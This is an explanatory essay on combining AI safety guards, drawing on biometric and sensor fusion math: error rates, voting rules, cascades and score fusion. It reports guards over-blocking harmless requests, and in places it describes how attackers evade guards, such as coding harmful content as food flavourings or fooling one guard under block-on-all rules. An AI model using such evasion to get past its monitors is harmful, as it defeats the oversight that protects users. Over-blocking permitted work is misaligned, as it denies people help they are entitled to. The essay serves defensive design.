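# Lessons for AI guard ensembles from multibiometric and multi-sensor decision fusion

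## How biometric systems, sensor networks and AI guards reach a joint decision

Decision fusion means combining the outputs of several imperfect detectors into one decision. In biometrics, the automated recognition of people by traits such as fingerprints, faces and irises, engineers in the 1970s first tested systems that measure more than one trait, and from the 1980s fusion made large automated fingerprint databases workable, according to ISO/IEC's *Multimodal and other multibiometric fusion* (2015), a technical report from two international standards bodies. In sensor networks, the same problem arose in military surveillance, where several radars or sonars watch one area and a central processor must decide whether a target is present.

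Developers of large language models now face a version of this problem too. They place safety classifiers, known as guards, around a model to catch requests and answers that could help someone do serious harm. A guard ensemble combines the verdicts or scores of several guards into one decision to admit or block. The arithmetic of combining detectors is the same for biometric systems, sensor networks and AI guards, but the opponents differ. A thief with a stolen phone gets a few tries at the fingerprint reader, while someone attacking a chatbot can often reword the same request many times and learn from each refusal.

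### From a sample to a decision

When someone tries to unlock a phone with a finger, the sensor captures an image of the fingertip, called the sample. Software extracts features from the image, usually the points where ridges end or fork, and collects them into a vector. A matcher compares this vector with the reference that the owner stored at enrolment and returns a number, the comparison score. The phone checks the score against a threshold and either unlocks or refuses. The threshold is necessary because two readings of the same finger never agree exactly. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US standards institute's rules for online identity, attributes this to measurement noise and variation in how people present themselves to the sensor.

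A prompt goes through similar steps. An input guard scores it for harmfulness, and if the score exceeds the threshold, the system refuses. Otherwise the model begins to write, and an output guard scores the text as it appears and can stop the answer partway. *Truth Lies Deep* (2026) describes this layering of input and output guards as the normal architecture of current deployments. Anthropic's earlier Constitutional Classifiers, guards against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, had this form.

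The parallel is limited because a matcher compares a sample with one person's stored reference, while a guard relies on a general concept of harmful text learned from examples. The scores also have opposite effects, since a high match score grants access while a high harm score blocks the text.

Many kinds of guard are in use. *guardscope* (2026), a study of the controls around AI agents, lists several:

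- Llama Guard is a language model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe.
- NeMo Guardrails is a toolkit in which developers script their own checks before and after the model call.
- Presidio finds and redacts sensitive data.
- LlamaFirewall is itself an ensemble. It joins a detector for jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safeguards) to a check on whether an agent still pursues its stated goal and a scanner for insecure code.

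Newer guards generate reasoning before giving a verdict. Among the 18 guards that *TRACE* (2026) tested, OpenAI's GPTSafeGuard and Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard write an explanation with the verdict.

Probes are another family of guards, which read the protected model's internal activations instead of its text. They need almost no extra compute because the model has already produced those activations. However, *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) points out that a probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, and that it cannot screen a prompt before that model starts processing it.

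Companies treat safeguards as separable from the model. Anthropic (2026) released one model in two configurations: Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that block high-risk biology and cybersecurity tasks, and Claude Mythos 5, with those safeguards lifted. Anthropic designed the safeguards for the later Fable 5.1 to block the same risky exchanges.

### Two error rates and one threshold

Any detector with a threshold can make two kinds of error. A guard's miss rate is the share of harmful items it admits, and its false-block rate is the share of benign items it blocks. The biometric equivalent of the miss rate is the false accept rate, the proportion of transactions with false identity claims that the system accepts. The equivalent of the false-block rate is the false reject rate, the proportion of transactions with true identity claims that the system rejects. Both biometric definitions come from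 *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), the test rules of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for sign-in technology.

The two rates depend on each other. Suppose a guard's scores for benign prompts form a bell curve centred on 0, and its scores for harmful prompts form an equally wide bell curve centred on 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. The curves overlap, so no threshold separates them cleanly. The false-block rate is the area under the benign curve above the threshold, and the miss rate is the area under the harmful curve below it:

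| Threshold | False-block rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 50% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 86% |

Each row is an operating point of the same guard. Moving the threshold does not make the guard any better at telling the two classes apart. What would help is moving the curves further apart or narrowing them. Daugman (2000), in *Biometric Decision Landscapes*, measured this separation with a quantity called d′ ("d-prime"):

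d′ = |μ₁ − μ₂| / √((σ₁² + σ₂²) / 2)

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the means of the two distributions and σ₁ and σ₂ their standard deviations. The guard in the table has a d′ of 2. With a d′ of 4, a guard held to the same 0.1% false-block rate would miss 18% of harmful prompts instead of 86%. Daugman also warned against quoting either error rate alone, since a system that rejects everybody has a perfect false accept rate. The fuller description is a curve that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold, the receiver operating characteristic or ROC curve.

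Biometrics and AI safety tend to set limits on opposite errors. NIST requires that at most 1 in 10,000 comparisons with an impostor produce a match, but only recommends that fewer than 5% of genuine comparisons fail, because a rejected owner can repeat the measurement or sign in another way. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic's account of its newer guards, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set thresholds so that a guard would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public dataset of chatbot conversations, and then measured how many attacks got through. Nearly all ordinary traffic is benign, so the refusal rate is a reasonable stand-in for the false-block rate. Statisticians call this approach of capping false alarms and then minimising misses the Neyman–Pearson criterion. It is standard in sensor detection, so the sensor literature is closer to guards on this point than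 the biometric literature is.

NIST's limit of 1 in 10,000 also covers only zero-effort impostors, people who claim another person's identity but present their own finger or face. For spoofs, which are fake traits such as a moulded fingerprint or a printed face, the recommended limit on acceptance is 7%, which is 700 times as lenient. NIST gives active impersonation as one reason not to rely on a biometric match alone. Similarly, one miss rate cannot describe how a guard performs on both harmful prompts that a tester collected in advance and prompts that an adaptive attacker rewrites to suit the defence.

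### Three vocabularies for the same events

| | AI guards | Biometrics | Sensor detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | Guard | Matcher | Sensor or node |
| What it should catch | Harmful item | Impostor | Target or signal |
| The ordinary case | Benign item | Genuine user | No target |
| The bad case gets through | Miss rate | False accept rate (per comparison: false match rate) | Probability of missed detection |
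| The ordinary case sets off the detector | False-block rate | False reject rate (per comparison: false non-match rate) | Probability of false alarm |
| Block if at least one detector objects | Block-on-any rule | AND | OR |
| Block only if every detector objects | Block-on-all rule | OR | AND |
| Block if at least k of n detectors object | Voting | Accept if at least n − k + 1 accept | k-out-of-n rule |
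| Typical attack | Jailbreak prompt | Presentation attack (spoof) | Corrupted ("Byzantine") sensor |

AND and OR have opposite meanings in biometrics and sensor networks. Biometric engineers apply the words to acceptance, so AND admits a person only if every matcher accepts. Sensor engineers apply them to detection. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025), the OR rule declares a target present if any sensor reports one. The biometric AND rejects a person if any matcher rejects, so it is the same rule as the sensor network's OR. For AI guards, both mean blocking if any guard flags. Someone who learns from a radar paper that OR catches the most targets and then uses OR in a fingerprint system will have chosen the most permissive rule, which admits a person if any matcher accepts.

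"FA" stands for false accept in biometrics and false alarm in the sensor literature, and these are opposite errors. Similarly, Daugman's Type I error is a Type II error in the sensor literature.

The last row of the table is only a loose match. A Byzantine attacker controls some of the sensors and falsifies their reports, whereas someone attacking a chatbot normally controls the text and leaves the guards intact. That is much closer to presenting a fake finger to a fingerprint reader.

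### Levels of fusion

Detectors can pool their information early or late. Ross, in *An Introduction to Multibiometrics*, sets out the possible levels:

- In sensor-level fusion the system merges raw data, for example several images of one face.
- In feature-level fusion it joins the features that different algorithms have extracted and makes a single comparison.
- In score-level fusion each matcher produces its own score, and the system combines the scores before it applies a threshold.
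- In decision-level fusion each matcher applies its own threshold first, and the system combines the yes-or-no verdicts.

(Ross also describes fusion of rankings, which applies when a system searches for a person among many candidates and has no obvious use in a decision to admit or block.)

Later fusion leaves less information to combine. When only decisions are fused, a matcher sends the same "yes" whether its score barely passes the threshold or far exceeds it. Late fusion is easier to build, however, and it is the only option when matchers output just their final decision, as many commercial ones do. Sensor networks have often had to send single bits because bandwidth or battery power was limited.

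Biometric researchers discuss score-level fusion more than fusion at any other level, since scores are easy to obtain and still indicate degrees of confidence. However, according to ISO/IEC, it typically requires knowing how scores are distributed for both genuine users and impostors, and these distributions are generally unknown in real systems. The problem is worse for AI guards, because an attacker who picks the prompts also shapes the distribution of harmful scores.

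AI guards already use both of the late levels. *Safe responses matter* (2026) describes OutGuard, which trains classifiers on the hidden states of different layers of a model and releases an answer if more than half of them vote that it is safe. That is decision-level fusion by majority. The production system of Cunningham and colleagues fuses scores instead. For exchanges that look suspicious it computes

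z = 0.55 · z(probe) + 0.45 · z(classifier)

where each z is a logit, the raw score before conversion to a probability, and then applies one threshold to the result.

The same team's "exchange classifier" resembles early fusion, in that a single guard reads the prompt and answer together before producing any score. The older pair of guards read them separately. Attackers exploited this by having the model write in a private code, for instance by calling chemical reagents food flavourings, so that the answer looked innocent without the prompt. If neither guard picked up the connection between prompt and answer, no rule for combining their verdicts could have recovered it.

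### Parallel and serial arrangement

In a parallel arrangement, every detector examines the case independently and reports to a fusion centre, which decides. In a serial or tandem arrangement, each detector passes its result to the next, and the last one decides. *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors* (Viswanathan and Varshney, 1997) compares the two for conditionally independent sensors, meaning that once the true state is known, one sensor's error doesn't help predict another's. With two sensors, the best serial design performs at least as well as the best parallel one, because the second sensor can make its own decision and then apply whatever rule the fusion centre would have used. With many sensors, the parallel design is better, because the miss probability of a serial chain falls towards zero much more slowly. Serial chains also accumulate delay, and a broken link in the middle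 degrades them badly.

Designers of guards mostly choose serial arrangements for a different reason, to save computation. Every sensor in the sensor engineer's tandem runs every time, whereas the later stages of a cascade run only when earlier ones leave the case undecided. Fingerprint databases have long worked this way, with matchers acting as a series of filters ordered from least to most computation. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard pipeline with three stages: a pattern filter, a light classifier that runs on an ordinary processor, and a neural model on a graphics processor. By default, a stage blocks if its score is above 0.65, allows if it is below 0.35, and passes anything in between to the next stage.

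In Anthropic's production system, a probe screens every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The full system refuses 0.05% of traffic. Because a flag from the probe only triggers a second check, the probe can have a higher false-alarm rate than would be tolerable if each flag caused a refusal. OpenAI's biology safeguard also starts with a stage that needs little compute, but that stage checks whether the content concerns biology, whereas Anthropic's first stage checks for harmful exchanges directly.

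The arrangement of the guards and the rule for combining their decisions are separate choices. An input guard followed by an output guard, either of which can refuse, runs in sequence and follows the block-on-any rule. A two-stage cascade that refuses only when the second stage confirms the first also runs in sequence, but it follows block-on-all. In such a cascade, a harmful prompt that the low-compute first stage lets through never reaches the better second stage. Cunningham and colleagues, in an earlier two-stage version, therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks, which meant sending about a tenth of all traffic to the second stage.

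### Why combine detectors at all

The oldest reason for fusion is accuracy. In NIST's *Studies of Biometric Fusion*, combining the scores of several images of each finger cut false rejects by 45% to 73%. But Daugman's *Combining Multiple Biometrics* showed that adding a weak test to a strong one can produce more errors than the strong test alone, depending on the thresholds.

Designers also combine detectors to cover cases that one alone would miss. A person whose fingers are too dry for the fingerprint reader may still have a readable iris, and a scanner for insecure code checks for flaws that a jailbreak detector was never trained to detect.

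An attacker can get past some fused systems by fooling only some of their parts. Ross wrote in 2007 that it becomes "increasingly difficult (if not impossible)" for an impostor to spoof several traits of the same person. This assumes that an attacker must defeat every part of the system, which later experiments with fake traits contradicted for several common fusion rules. Even in theory, the assumption holds only for block-on-any. Under block-on-all, fooling a single guard is enough, and in a weighted sum, one very reassuring score can outweigh another guard's alarm.

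Guard ensembles also differ from the systems Ross had in mind. An impostor who has to spoof both a face and a fingerprint must make two fakes, which take different skills. Text guards usually judge the same prompt or answer, so they are more like several algorithms examining one fingerprint image. The attacker has to craft only one attack, but it must get past all the guards at once, and how hard that is depends largely on whether the guards tend to miss the same attacks.

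## Combining yes-or-no verdicts: AND, OR and voting rules

The arithmetic is simplest when guards err independently given the true class of the prompt, with no tendency to miss the same attacks. Real guards' errors are often correlated, which changes the results considerably. The independent case is still the place to start because it shows how each combining rule affects the two error rates.

### Formulas for the three rules

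Let guard i have miss rate mᵢ and false-block rate fᵢ. Under the block-on-any rule, a harmful prompt gets through only if every guard misses it, and a benign prompt gets through only if no guard flags it. For n independent guards this gives

miss rate = m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

false-block rate = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₙ)

Under block-on-all, the two formulas change places:

miss rate = 1 − (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂) … (1 − mₙ)

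false-block rate = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ

So, as Daugman pointed out, each rule lowers one error rate below the best detector's and raises the other above the worst detector's.

Voting rules lie between these extremes. Suppose n guards all have the same rates m and f, and the system blocks if at least k of them flag. The number of flags then follows a binomial distribution, and adding up the relevant cases gives

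false-block rate = Σ C(n, i) fⁱ (1 − f)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

miss rate = Σ C(n, i) (1 − m)ⁱ mⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to k − 1

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i guards out of n. *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (2013) uses the false-alarm formula for sensors. Setting k = 1 gives block-on-any, and k = n gives block-on-all.

For identical independent detectors, some k-of-n rule is the best possible way to combine the verdicts, a standard result that *Theoretical Bounds in Minimax Decentralized Hypothesis Testing* (2013) relies on. Each flag multiplies the odds that the prompt is harmful by (1 − m)/f, and each guard that stays silent multiplies them by m/(1 − f). It makes no difference which guards flagged, only how many, so the best rule is to block once the count is high enough. (With guards of unequal quality it does make a difference, and equal votes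 are then no longer optimal.)

### Daugman's example

Daugman asked what happens when a strong biometric test is combined with a weaker one. The weaker test errs 1 time in 100 and the stronger 1 time in 1,000, and each operates at its crossover point, where false accepts and false rejects are equally frequent. He then imagined 100,000 attempts by impostors and 100,000 by genuine users:

| | False accepts | False rejects | All errors |
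|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker test alone | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Stronger test alone | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Accept only if both accept (biometric AND) | 1 | 1,099 | 1,100 |
| Accept if either accepts (biometric OR) | 1,099 | 1 | 1,100 |

The 1,099 is (0.01 + 0.001 − 0.00001) × 100,000. Adding the weaker test either way produces 5.5 times as many errors as using the stronger test alone.

Under AND, the weaker test changes the outcome only when it rejects someone the stronger test accepts. This happens to 999 genuine users and 99 impostors, so these rejections are wrong about ten times as often as they are right and add a net 900 errors.

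Daugman concluded that the weaker test needs a different threshold. Under AND, its false reject rate must be less than twice the stronger test's crossover error rate. Under OR, the same limit applies to its false accept rate. In the example, the limit is 0.2%, well below the weaker test's 1%.

This condition is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose the stronger test stays at its crossover rate e, and the weaker test has false reject rate r and false accept rate a. Under AND, the wrong vetoes are a share (1 − e)r of genuine users and the right ones a share e(1 − a) of impostors. With equal numbers of each, adding the weaker test pays only if

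r / (1 − a) < e / (1 − e)

which means that r must be below roughly e itself, not 2e. A false reject rate of 0.15% would meet Daugman's condition, yet the pair would make about 250 false rejects, which is already more than the 200 errors of the stronger test alone.

### Why new thresholds reverse the verdict

The example shows that a detector tuned to work alone is badly tuned for use in a pair, not that weak detectors are useless. Under AND, any one test can cause a rejection, so each test should reject less readily than it would alone.

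If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a crossover rate of 1% corresponds to a d′ of 4.65, and one of 0.1% to a d′ of 6.18. Changing only the thresholds, with the same tests and the same rule, can then greatly reduce the pair's errors. If the weaker test's threshold is moved until it rejects only 1 genuine user in 10,000, it accepts 17.5% of impostors, which would make it a poor test on its own. But the pair then makes 110 false rejects and about 18 false accepts, or 128 errors instead of 1,100. Moving the stronger test's threshold as well lowers the total to about 90, less than half the number the stronger test makes alone.

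Daugman made the same point for tests of equal power. If his iris recognition system requires both eyes to match, the criterion for each eye can be loosened to let up to 38% of the bits in the two iris codes disagree. This greatly reduces false rejects and keeps false accepts extremely rare.

*Optimal decision fusion and its application on 3D face recognition* (Tao, van Rootseler and colleagues, 2007) turned this into a general method, which *Hybrid Fusion for Biometrics* (Tao and Veldhuis) later extended. The method uses each matcher's ROC curve to compare the possible combinations of operating points, and keeps the combination with the highest detection rate for genuine users at each overall false accept rate. The result is never worse than any single matcher at the same false accept rate, because the optimisation can set an unhelpful matcher to accept everyone, which removes it from an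 AND rule.

In the equivalent guard ensemble, which blocks a prompt if any guard flags it, tuning sets a useless guard's threshold so high that it never flags. However, the guarantee holds only for the score distributions used in tuning. Tao and Veldhuis had 25,520 genuine scores and about 2.6 million impostor scores for tuning. Guard developers have plenty of benign traffic, but their harmful examples are fewer and less representative because attackers keep changing their prompts.

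### False blocks add up across guards

If five independent guards each block 1% of benign prompts, the block-on-any rule blocks 1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9% of them. Ten such guards block 9.6%. Daugman used the same formula to show why searching a database is harder than checking one identity: a matcher with a false accept rate of 0.1% has an 18% chance of at least one false match among 200 unrelated people.

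Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, gives bounds for separate alarms that hold whether or not the alarms are independent: the combined rate is at least the highest individual rate and at most the sum of them all. For the five guards, the combined rate is therefore between 1% and 5%. Real stacks can exceed the upper bound because some safeguards change the prompt or answer that others then judge. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), an assembled stack refused 83% of benign test prompts, while its members, run separately, refused 60% between them.

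To hold the total at 1%, each of five independent guards can have a false-block rate of 1 − 0.99^(1/5), or about 0.2%. Statisticians call this the Šidák correction. Dividing 1% by five, the Bonferroni correction, gives almost the same figure and needs no independence. Tighter thresholds cost detections, though. A guard with a d′ of 2 misses 63% of harmful prompts at a false-block rate of 1%, and 81% at 0.2%. The table shows what happens to five such guards under each voting rule, assuming bell curves and independent errors:

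| Block if at least | False blocks, each guard left at 1% | Misses, each guard left at 1% | False-block rate per guard for a 1% total | Misses at a 1% total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 flags | 4.9% | 10% | 0.2% | 35% |
| 2 of 5 flag | 0.1% | 39% | 3.3% | 12% |
| 3 of 5 flag | 0.001% | 73% | 10.6% | 8% |
| 4 of 5 flag | under 0.0001% | 93% | 22% | 9% |
| 5 of 5 flag | under 0.0001% | 99% | 40% | 19% |

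With thresholds unchanged, block-on-any catches the most attacks, but it also blocks nearly five times as many benign prompts as a single guard. When the thresholds are re-tuned to give every rule the same total false-block rate, block-on-any misses the most attacks of the five rules, and a simple majority misses less than a quarter as many. Five re-tuned guards under block-on-any still miss far fewer attacks than one guard does (35% against 63%). These figures are for harmful prompts that nobody has tailored to the guards. An attacker who can tailor prompts must fool all five guards under block-on-any but only three under a simple majority.

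Real detectors can lose much more than this when thresholds are tight. *From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors of prompt injection (instructions planted in text to hijack a model) on 47,611 examples that differed from the data used for tuning. At a false-block rate of 1%, the best detector, a commercial decision model called Jev, caught 12.5% of attacks. GPT-5.5 acting as a judge caught 8.4%, and two small classifiers from Meta caught about 1% each. A guard with a d′ of 2 would catch 37% at the same rate. All four detectors would catch even less at the 0.2% false-block rate that each member of a block-on-any ensemble of five would have to meet.

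Reported gains from adding guards often leave out the increase in false alarms. Leong took 49 prompts that had evaded one safety classifier with an optimised string of extra tokens, then added up to three other classifiers and counted an alarm from any of them as a detection. The best single addition caught 46 of the 49, the best pair caught 48, and adding the third caught no more. Each added classifier had a threshold that about 5% of clean inputs would exceed, so if false alarms were independent, the combined rate would be about 5% with one added classifier, 9.8% with two and 14.3% with three. Leong did not re-tune the thresholds and therefore describes the detection rates as an upper bound.

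False blocks matter commercially as well as statistically. In August 2026, Anthropic made Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards block about 85% less often because they had been stopping too many harmless requests (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). It kept the blocks on fields such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can be used to treat people or to harm them.

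### Counting errors when attacks are rare

Daugman's total of 1,100 errors gives equal weight to impostors and genuine users, because he assumed equal numbers of each. Chatbot traffic is nothing like this. Suppose that 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and that two guards with the error rates of Daugman's tests screen 10 million requests:

| | Benign requests blocked | Harmful requests admitted |
|---|---|---|
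| Stronger guard alone | 9,999 | 1 |
| Block-on-any | 109,889 | 0.01 |
| Block-on-all | 100 | 11 |

The two rules no longer tie. Block-on-all now makes about one-ninetieth as many total errors as the stronger guard alone, while block-on-any makes 11 times as many.

A plain count of errors is a poor guide here too, since it treats refusing a homework question and helping to make a weapon as equally bad. The best choice depends on how many wrongful blocks a developer would accept to stop one attack. Of the three options, block-on-all is best if that number is below about 990, and block-on-any is best if it is above about 100,000. In between, the stronger guard alone is best, at least until someone re-tunes the thresholds.

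The same reasoning can be used to choose k in a voting rule. For the five guards with a d′ of 2, each at a false-block rate of 1%, a flag multiplies the odds of harm by 37, and a guard that doesn't flag multiplies them by 0.63. If the odds start at 1 in 10,000, one flag out of five leaves them at about 1 to 1,660. Two flags bring them to 1 to 28, and three to 2 to 1. Blocking on a single flag makes sense only if admitting one attack is at least as bad as refusing about 1,660 benign requests. That tradeoff seems reasonable for help with biological weapons, but it plainly isn't for most of what guards screen for, such as rude language.

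Google's researchers faced this choice when they set thresholds for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), they weighted the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the miss rate because attacks are so rare. These weights apply to rates, not numbers of requests, so if 1 request in 10,000 is an attack, one missed attack still counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms. The researchers gave false positives on benign cybersecurity questions 1/25 of the weight of those on ordinary traffic because they considered occasional errors there acceptable.

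### Cascades and final decisions

In a serial cascade, the later stage sees only some of the traffic, and the combining rule depends on which part it sees. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026), a study of safety checks for models that handle images and text, distinguishes two policies:

- A confirming cascade sends on what the first stage flags, and blocks only if the second stage agrees. This is block-on-all.
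- A screening cascade sends on what the first stage does not flag, and blocks if either stage flags. This is block-on-any.

A cascade has the same error rates as a parallel pair under the same rule, but the two kinds of cascade need very different amounts of computation. If the first stage flags 1% of traffic, a confirming cascade runs the second stage on that 1%, while a screening cascade runs it on the other 99%, so only the confirming cascade saves much computation. The study also describes an earlier implementation that combined the computation of a confirming cascade with detections counted under the screening rule, which no real system could achieve.

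A confirming cascade makes flags more trustworthy but misses more real cases. *Agentic Security* (2026), a survey of AI tools for penetration testing, gives an example in which 5% of cases are real. The first stage catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 30% of the rest, so only 14% of its flags are correct. Adding a second stage that catches 85% of real cases and wrongly flags 10% of the others raises this to 57%, provided the two stages err independently, but lowers detection from 90% to 76.5%.

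The loss of true cases is clearer in long cascades. In an example from *Optimal Reserve Price for Online Ads Trading Based on Inventory Identification* (2017), ten stages each pass on 95% of true cases and 52% of false ones. The whole cascade wrongly flags 0.14% of false cases but finds only 60% of true ones. To find 90% of true cases, each stage would have to pass on about 99% of them.

A stage's threshold should therefore depend on which of its decisions are final. In a confirming cascade, the first stage's clearances are final, so the cascade cannot catch more attacks than that stage does. The first stage's threshold should therefore be low. In a screening cascade, the first stage's blocks are final, so its threshold should be high.

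*Escalate or Close* (2026) measured how many attacks a weak first stage can miss. The task was to spot attacks on web servers and escalate them for closer examination. Used alone, Jev escalated 99% of path traversal attacks, which try to reach files outside the folders a server is meant to expose. The training data contained no attacks of this type. In a second setup, a lightweight model screened the traffic first and forwarded only the most suspicious 20% to Jev. The share of path traversal attacks escalated fell to 19% when the first stage was a simple model of short text sequences, and to 79% when it was ModernBERT, a small language model.

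A set of hand-written rules did much better on this family (97%), although they were written without attack data. But on recent exploits, the cascade with the rules escalated only 73%, compared with 98% for Jev alone. It escalated only 29% of attacks that bypass a login. The rules gave most of these a score of zero, the same as ordinary traffic, so they never reached Jev and its accuracy could not help.

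A confirming cascade can work well if its first stage has a low threshold for sending exchanges to the second. Cunningham and colleagues compared a single classifier that judged every exchange with a two-stage cascade whose first stage flagged nearly all known attacks. Paid testers found serious vulnerabilities at almost the same rate in both, about 0.009 per thousand attempts, and the refusal rates on real traffic were also nearly equal (0.038% and 0.036%). The cascade used 5.4 times less computation, although newer models and a more efficient pipeline account for much of that saving. The vulnerability rates are based on only two and five discoveries, so a moderate difference is still possible.

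Google's Gemini cascade has two thresholds, like the pipeline of Majhi and colleagues, and sends on only the scores in between. Its first stage therefore makes final errors of both kinds:

miss rate = (share of harmful prompts cleared at once) + (share sent on) × (second stage's miss rate on those)

The false-block rate has the same structure. The Google researchers found that combining a probe with a language model could produce fewer errors than the language model alone, but that sending more traffic to the language model made the results worse beyond some point. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the exact ordering of the options is unclear.

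This design relies on the first stage giving uncertain scores when it is wrong. Lan and colleagues found that its wrong scores were often confident. The larger of the two Meta classifiers missed 93% of attacks at its default threshold, and gave those it missed an average attack probability of 1%. When the researchers sent the most uncertain cases to a GPT-5.5 reviewer, they had to send more than 91.8% of all inputs to get the share of missed attacks down to 1% or less. At that point the system also blocked over 40% of benign inputs, because they had set the reviewer to flag almost anything. The average delay was about 3.7 seconds, compared with 3.9 seconds when every input went to the reviewer. The test set was 88% attacks, so the share sent to the reviewer would differ in ordinary traffic, but attacks missed with high confidence would still be a problem.

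### Voting among language model judges

*Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (March 2026) tested whether several language models judge prompts better together than alone. Le, Goh and Tang, who work for GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, collected 929 prompts. Of these, 770 were benign prompts from public service chatbots, including some that look like attacks, such as a request to ignore previous prompts and answer a question about taxi claims. The other 159 were attacks that GPT-4o had generated and refined against such chatbots.

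Each of five judges gave a verdict and a confidence level, which the researchers converted to a score of 0, 0.2 or 0.4 for "safe" and 0.6, 0.8 or 1 for "attack". They took a weighted average of the scores and applied a threshold. This is more flexible than a plain vote, but each judge has only six possible scores, so any choice of weights and threshold amounts to a list of the score combinations that count as an attack. They chose weights and thresholds on four fifths of the data, tested on the remaining fifth, and repeated this five times. They measured performance by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of attacks caught).

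| Judges combined | Combinations tested | Better than their best smaller combination | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | – | 0.880 (GPT-5.1) |
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 0.896 (GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini) |
| 3 | 10 | 2 | 0.901 (the same two and Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 0.899 (the same three and Gemini 3 Flash) |

The largest gain from pairing was 0.024, for GPT-5 mini with Claude Haiku 4.5, and the largest loss was 0.028, for Claude Haiku 4.5 with Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. Le and colleagues conclude that adding models often amplifies conflicting signals, and that choosing complementary judges matters more than having many.

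The negative part of this conclusion is somewhat too strong. It compares triples and quadruples with the best smaller combination, chosen after seeing the results, which is a demanding standard. Six of the ten triples and four of the five quadruples beat their best single member. The differences are also small for a set of 159 attacks. Near these scores, catching one more attack raises F1 by about 0.004, so the best pair's advantage over GPT-5.1 amounts to four or five prompts. The study gives no confidence intervals.

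The losses may also come from overfitting, a simpler cause than conflicting signals. If the weights can go to zero, an extra judge cannot lower the best score on the tuning data, because the search can ignore that judge, just as Tao and Veldhuis's method can switch off a useless matcher. But an extra judge can lower the score on new data when a search over many weights fits chance patterns in a small sample. Each tuning set here contained only about 127 attacks, and every added judge made overfitting easier.

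F1 also depends on how common attacks are, and they made up 17% of this test set. At a threshold of 0.5, GPT-5.1 alone caught 125 attacks and wrongly flagged 3 benign prompts, a precision of 98%. If 1 prompt in 10,000 were an attack and the error rates stayed the same, its precision would be about 2%. The benign prompts were deliberately tricky, so its precision would probably be higher on ordinary traffic. A judge that adds a few detections and a few false alarms can therefore raise F1 in the test and still be a bad addition to a live service. GovTech uses a single judge for its own chatbots, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which was the weakest of the five in the ensemble test but answers in about 1.5 seconds.

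## Combining scores: sum, product, minimum and likelihood ratio rules

Each of Le and colleagues' judges could give only six scores. Most matchers and many guards return much finer scores, and score-level fusion uses that extra detail. For this to work, a given score must mean the same thing for every detector, and much of the work in biometric fusion has been on making scores comparable.

### A worked example with two guards

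Suppose two guards err independently. Each gives benign prompts scores from a bell curve centred on 0 and harmful prompts scores from a bell curve centred on 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. The developer allows a total false-block rate of 1%:

| Rule | Setting that gives 1% false blocks | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| One guard alone | Threshold 2.33 | 25% |
| Block-on-any | Threshold 2.57 for each guard (0.5% false blocks each) | 11% |
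| Block-on-all | Threshold 1.28 for each guard (10% false blocks each) | 8.4% |
| Sum of the two scores | Threshold 3.29 for the sum | 2.8% |

For benign prompts, the sum has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of √2, so the threshold is 2.33 × √2 = 3.29. For harmful prompts, the mean is 6. The pair's d′ is therefore 6/√2 = 4.24, compared with 3 for one guard. More generally, adding the scores of n equally good independent guards multiplies d′ by √n.

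The table already includes the maximum and minimum rules under other names. Blocking when the larger of the two scores passes a threshold is block-on-any, and blocking when the smaller score passes it is block-on-all.

Two prompts show where the sum gains. The first scores 2.4 with both guards. Neither score reaches 2.57, so block-on-any admits the prompt, although such a pair of scores is about 220 times as likely for a harmful prompt as for a benign one. The second prompt scores 2.7 and −1. Block-on-any stops it because of the 2.7, although this pair is about 50 times as likely for a benign prompt. The sum gets both right. (All of this assumes prompts that nobody has tailored to the guards. The ranking of the rules changes once an attacker has fooled one of the two, as a later section works out.)

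### The likelihood ratio rule

The figures 220 and 50 are likelihood ratios. For scores s₁ to sₙ, the ratio is

Λ = p(s₁, …, sₙ | harmful) / p(s₁, …, sₙ | benign)

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that, among all rules with a given false-block rate, none misses fewer harmful items than the rule that blocks when Λ exceeds a threshold. Blocking a particular combination of scores raises both the detection rate and the false-block rate, and Λ is the ratio of the first increase to the second. A developer who blocks the combinations with the highest ratios first, and stops when the false-block rate reaches its limit, therefore detects as many harmful items as that limit allows.

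If the guards are conditionally independent, Λ is the product of their separate ratios, so its logarithm is a sum. For the two guards above,

log Λ = 3(s₁ + s₂) − 9

This depends only on s₁ + s₂, so no rule of any kind can beat the plain sum in that example.

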